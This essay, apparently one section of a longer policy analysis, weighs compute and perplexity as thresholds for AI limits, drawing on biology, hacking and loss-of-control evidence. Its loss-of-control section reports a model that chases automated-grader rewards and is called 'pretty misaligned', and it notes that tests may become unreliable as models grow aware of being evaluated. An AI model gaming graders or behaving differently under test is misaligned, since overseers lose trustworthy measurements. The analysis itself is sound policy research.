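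In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many reported jumps in ability, like GPT-3's in arithmetic, come from how the answers are scored. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit, much of the jump became a gradual improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a harsher score. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) likewise say that nonlinear scoring can make an ability seem to emerge.

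The choice of scoring method may not explain every sudden jump in ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that models of different sizes scored about equally well when they had the same loss. On several harder tests, scores stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, even with a smoother scoring method. This is good evidence that loss is a better guide to ability than size is, and it suggests that some abilities do have a threshold.

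Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is useful to a regulator because it means partial scores can give advance warning. Someone who had measured reliability per step could have forecast the jump in the table, but only with very precise measurements. If the true reliability per step could be anywhere between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent, success at the 100-step task could be anywhere between 22 and 61 per cent. The regulator also has to know which steps to measure, and nobody knows that for a danger that hasn't been seen yet.

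Zhao and Ren show that forecasts of the loss itself also become less certain as developers extrapolate further beyond their pilot runs.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using loss itself as a basis for limits on AI development. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes pre-training as building a general "intelligence substrate" that later training and prompting draw on. He argues that developers should therefore compare the pre-trained models, and that the best single measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. Benchmarks keep going out of date, whereas OpenAI has tracked this measure for years.

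OpenAI also published its own results, which companies usually keep secret. It tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its code that they hadn't trained on, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then reported a result on the same data. The perplexity column below assumes natural logarithms, as is conventional.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the company says about it |
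|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | Similar to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| A later OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More "transformative" abilities, not yet known |

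These figures are low partly because code is more repetitive than prose, so nobody should compare them with losses on ordinary text.

Pachocki thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, faster than researchers can improve safety methods. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

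In a separate statement, OpenAI makes the same proposal in broader terms. It wants evolving limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, and proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each capability threshold. It calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" but would use it alongside other evaluations. The main condition for passing the first threshold would be that people can still monitor the model.

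There is no limit to judge yet, because Pachocki set neither a first threshold nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

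### What the loss figures miss

The most damaging objection comes from OpenAI's own graph. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI blogger thezvi (2026), notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on the graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The scores of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close to each other. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, so on these figures nearly all the improvement came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A cap on loss set a little below GPT-4's level would probably have allowed GPT-5.2.

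According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that one weakness of the measure is that it does not reflect advances outside pre-training. He says that step-by-step reasoning improves a model drastically without reducing its perplexity. A limit on loss would therefore need a separate rule for post-training, as a limit on pre-training compute does.

Part of the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so newer models would look worse than they are. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact. Thezvi doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

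Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests comparing companies by bits per byte instead. This measure divides the loss by the amount of text that each token covers:

bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Loss per token isn't directly comparable between models whose tokens differ in average length, so it has to be converted to bits per byte. A model with a loss of 0.80 and tokens that average 4 bytes needs 0.29 bits per byte, while a model with a higher loss of 0.90 and tokens that average 5 bytes needs only 0.26. Microsoft could skip this conversion because its model uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data. Suleyman calls that access a special case and says that other companies will need different test sets.

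A lower loss doesn't always mean fewer mistakes, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing the model with lower perplexity doesn't always pick the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose each token is a choice between two options. Model A always gives the right option a 60 per cent chance, so its first choice is never wrong, and its loss is 0.51. Model B gives the right option a 99 per cent chance nine times in ten and a 20 per cent chance otherwise, so its first choice is wrong one time in ten, yet its loss is only 0.17. Large models trained in similar ways probably don't differ this much, but a threshold might have to separate models whose losses differ by a few hundredths.

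Nobody knows how low the loss could go, either. Code is never completely predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and Pachocki expects small reductions near that floor to bring large leaps in intelligence. With the round exponent of 0.15 from the first section, reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 takes 3 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, but 46 times as much if it is 0.6. Negotiators could therefore agree on a limit of 0.69 and have very different ideas of how much further development it allowed.

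Finally, the graph shows that abilities appeared as loss fell, but it doesn't prove that lower loss produced them, because everything about these models was improving at once. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He may be right that new abilities will arrive at a loss of around 0.7, but a regulator would have to decide whether to permit that model without knowing what those abilities would be.

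### What loss would add to a compute limit

Despite these problems, a limit on loss, unlike a fixed limit on compute, would tighten automatically as training methods improved. For this reason, Tenobrus, who works at the AI testing organisation METR but was speaking personally, prefers to base pacing on perplexity rather than compute. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, calls perplexity a natural measure for setting limits.

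Microsoft's new model gives an idea of how much training efficiency could matter. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) says the company pre-trained the model, MAI-Base-2, on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors in 38 days. If each processor can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 20 to 40 per cent of that speed, pre-training took between 2.6 × 10^25 and 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports Microsoft's claim that this pre-training was 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro Base's. If so, matching Microsoft's model with DeepSeek's methods would take roughly 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

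California's law would cover the DeepSeek version but not Microsoft's, although both would predict text equally well. A limit on loss would cover both or neither. However, the efficiency figure comes from Microsoft itself, and the advantage might shrink or grow at another scale.

Loss is also convenient to measure during training. It falls gradually, so a developer could stop the run when loss reaches the limit. A test of whether a model can finish a 100-step task might show no progress until very late in the run. Before training starts, though, a developer can only forecast the loss from smaller runs.

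A loss limit is much harder to verify than a compute limit. To check a loss, inspectors need the pre-trained model, the test data and some assurance that the developer hasn't submitted a weaker model. The test data have to stay secret, or developers could train on them. But a Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept a score based on private American code, and an American developer wouldn't want to hand over its best model for testing in China.

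The choice of test data opens another loophole. A model trained on DNA sequences would have a high loss on OpenAI's code, and so would a language model that had seen little code. Either could comply with a loss limit based on that code and still be dangerous in its own field. A treaty would need several test sets, and negotiators would have to agree on a limit for each.

Loss would therefore work better as an addition to a compute limit than as a replacement. Inspectors could use compute to find large training runs, then require developers to report the loss as training proceeds. An unexpectedly low loss would reveal that somebody had found a better method. Reporting wouldn't help against hidden runs.

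Companies could start by publishing their own series, even if the numbers aren't comparable at first. thezvi wants Anthropic and Google to do this and thinks the trend within each model family is the most useful part. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests. It may also be reluctant to publish before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share sale ends.

### Biological weapons

Specialised biology models can do a great deal with little compute. One example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very useful to biologists, though it isn't a weapon. DeepMind trained it for about eleven days on 128 processor cores. Even at full speed, those cores would have performed less than 10^22 FLOP in that time, so MIRI's draft would have allowed the training without a declaration.

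Some newer sequence models are much larger. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The 6ND formula puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Both models exceed MIRI's limit but are well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Training data can matter more than compute or loss. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data, so the model handled such sequences poorly. Training a model of the same size with those genomes included would have taken practically the same compute.

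General-purpose language models offer a cleaner test of this point. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. Training each model on about 550 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The models trained on filtered data knew far less about the hazardous topics but did equally well on unrelated tests.

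The filtered models also resisted tampering much longer than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But a filtered model could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool, so filtering helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

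These results are strong evidence against using compute to predict biological danger. Two models with the same architecture, the same compute and almost the same general ability can differ greatly in what they know about pathogens. A compute limit still helps in one way, because a larger model can absorb more rare facts if its developer doesn't filter them out.

A model's knowledge also has to help people succeed at practical work. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help novices in a real laboratory. They assigned 153 participants to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone, then gave them harmless tasks of the kind that virology requires. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

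Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on finishing the whole sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

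The models in the trial did well on written biology tests but gave novices at most a modest advantage in laboratory work. Estimates of the danger based on training compute, or even on test scores, would probably have been too high. Later models may help more, and the trial did not measure how much models help people who already have laboratory skills.

### Hacking

Hacking depends less on obscure facts and more on programming and persistence, which improve with general ability. OpenAI says that transformative cybersecurity abilities appeared as its models' log-perplexity fell below 0.8. The test data are code, so this measure is more relevant to hacking than to biology.

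The UK's AI Security Institute has measured AI models' progress at attacking simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. In one, the model must complete a 32-step attack on a fictional company, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Raising the allowance to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the best single run reached step 22.

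A few weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. The earlier arithmetic helps explain this apparent leap. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right just over 96 per cent of the time to finish in three attempts out of ten. At 90 per cent per step, it would finish only about one attempt in 30. Counting completed steps would therefore have given a regulator earlier warning than counting completed attacks.

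These results track release dates and inference compute. Nobody outside the companies knows how much training compute the models took, so the study can't show how closely hacking ability follows training compute. Training compute is probably a fair guide to which models might be the first to manage an attack of this kind, but a worse guide to which models can manage it a year later.

The institute estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that also holds for attacks on whole networks, defenders have less than a year between the first closed model that can carry out such an attack and the first downloadable one. They could use a screen based on compute to identify when that period begins. A ban could prevent the first model from being built, but only if the limit is below the compute needed for such an attack, which the ranges don't measure.

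The networks in these tests are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they have no staff watching for intruders. Finishing the range is therefore evidence of a model's skill, but it doesn't predict how many companies the model could break into.

### Loss of control

Supporters of a ban worry most about a system escaping human control, the danger for which the evidence on compute is weakest. No one has identified a level of compute or loss at which this danger begins. In another essay, OpenAI says that an AI could become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it didn't match all of them. It isn't clear which abilities would be enough, and this can't be determined from the total number of operations used in training.

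Automated AI research is one way people could lose control of AI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, describes it as a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at having clever ideas. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, the company attributes this mainly to its long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

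Training compute should be a reasonable guide to when AI models become good enough at research to start a loop in which they help build better models, because research draws on many general abilities at once. Compute becomes a much worse guide once the loop is running, because better methods would quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability, making any limit set from past models too high.

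A dangerous system also needs a disposition to act against people's wishes, and no known law relates this disposition to compute. Research on loss predicts how well a model performs a task, not what it will try to do. Two models with equal loss can behave quite differently if their developers reward different things during post-training.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be an example of a model becoming more capable without becoming better behaved. Its base model has a much lower loss than GPT-5.2's, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds Astra bad at working out what users want, inclined to chase whatever an automated grader will reward, and "pretty misaligned". This is one commentator's impression of one model, so it can't establish a trend, but it counts against assuming that lower loss brings better behaviour.

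Tests could in principle measure dispositions directly, but Pachocki expects current methods of auditing them to get worse as models become more aware that they are being tested or trained. He believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If tests become less trustworthy as loss falls, a limit on compute or loss becomes somewhat more useful as a fallback. The limit would mark the point where tests stop being reliable, which researchers would still have to find, but it wouldn't identify which models are dangerous.

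### Testing the link on graded models

On this evidence, compute is most useful for predicting when models built by similar methods will gain broad abilities, including those used in hacking and AI research. It is much less useful for predicting abilities in biology, where filtering the data or narrowing a model's training can matter more than a large difference in compute. Nobody has shown that compute helps predict a model's dispositions.

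Researchers could check this ranking by training models at 10^22, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. At each level they would train two models with an older method and two with a newer one, including hazardous biology in the training data for one of each pair and filtering it out for the other. They would give all sixteen models the same post-training and measure each model's loss separately on code, ordinary prose and biology. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the sixteen models would cost around $45 million.

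They would then test the models on harmless stand-ins for each danger, such as written questions about biology, simulated networks with a score for every step, and small research projects in machine learning. They could also record how often a model breaks its instructions to get a better score. Before testing the largest models, they would publish forecasts based on the smaller ones.

The most informative comparison would be between models with the same loss but different compute. Suppose a newer model trained with 10^23 FLOP had the same loss as an older one trained with 10^24. If the two were equally good at hacking, the case for adding loss to a treaty would be much stronger. If the newer one were far better, OpenAI's measure would have failed to track the danger it was meant to track.

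The filtered and unfiltered pairs would show how large a difference in compute has the same effect as filtering the data. If rule-breaking rose steadily across all four compute levels, that would be the first solid reason to think that a compute limit restrains models' dispositions as well as their abilities. But even 10^25 FLOP is well below what it takes to train the largest current models, so the experiment could miss behaviour that appears only above that level.
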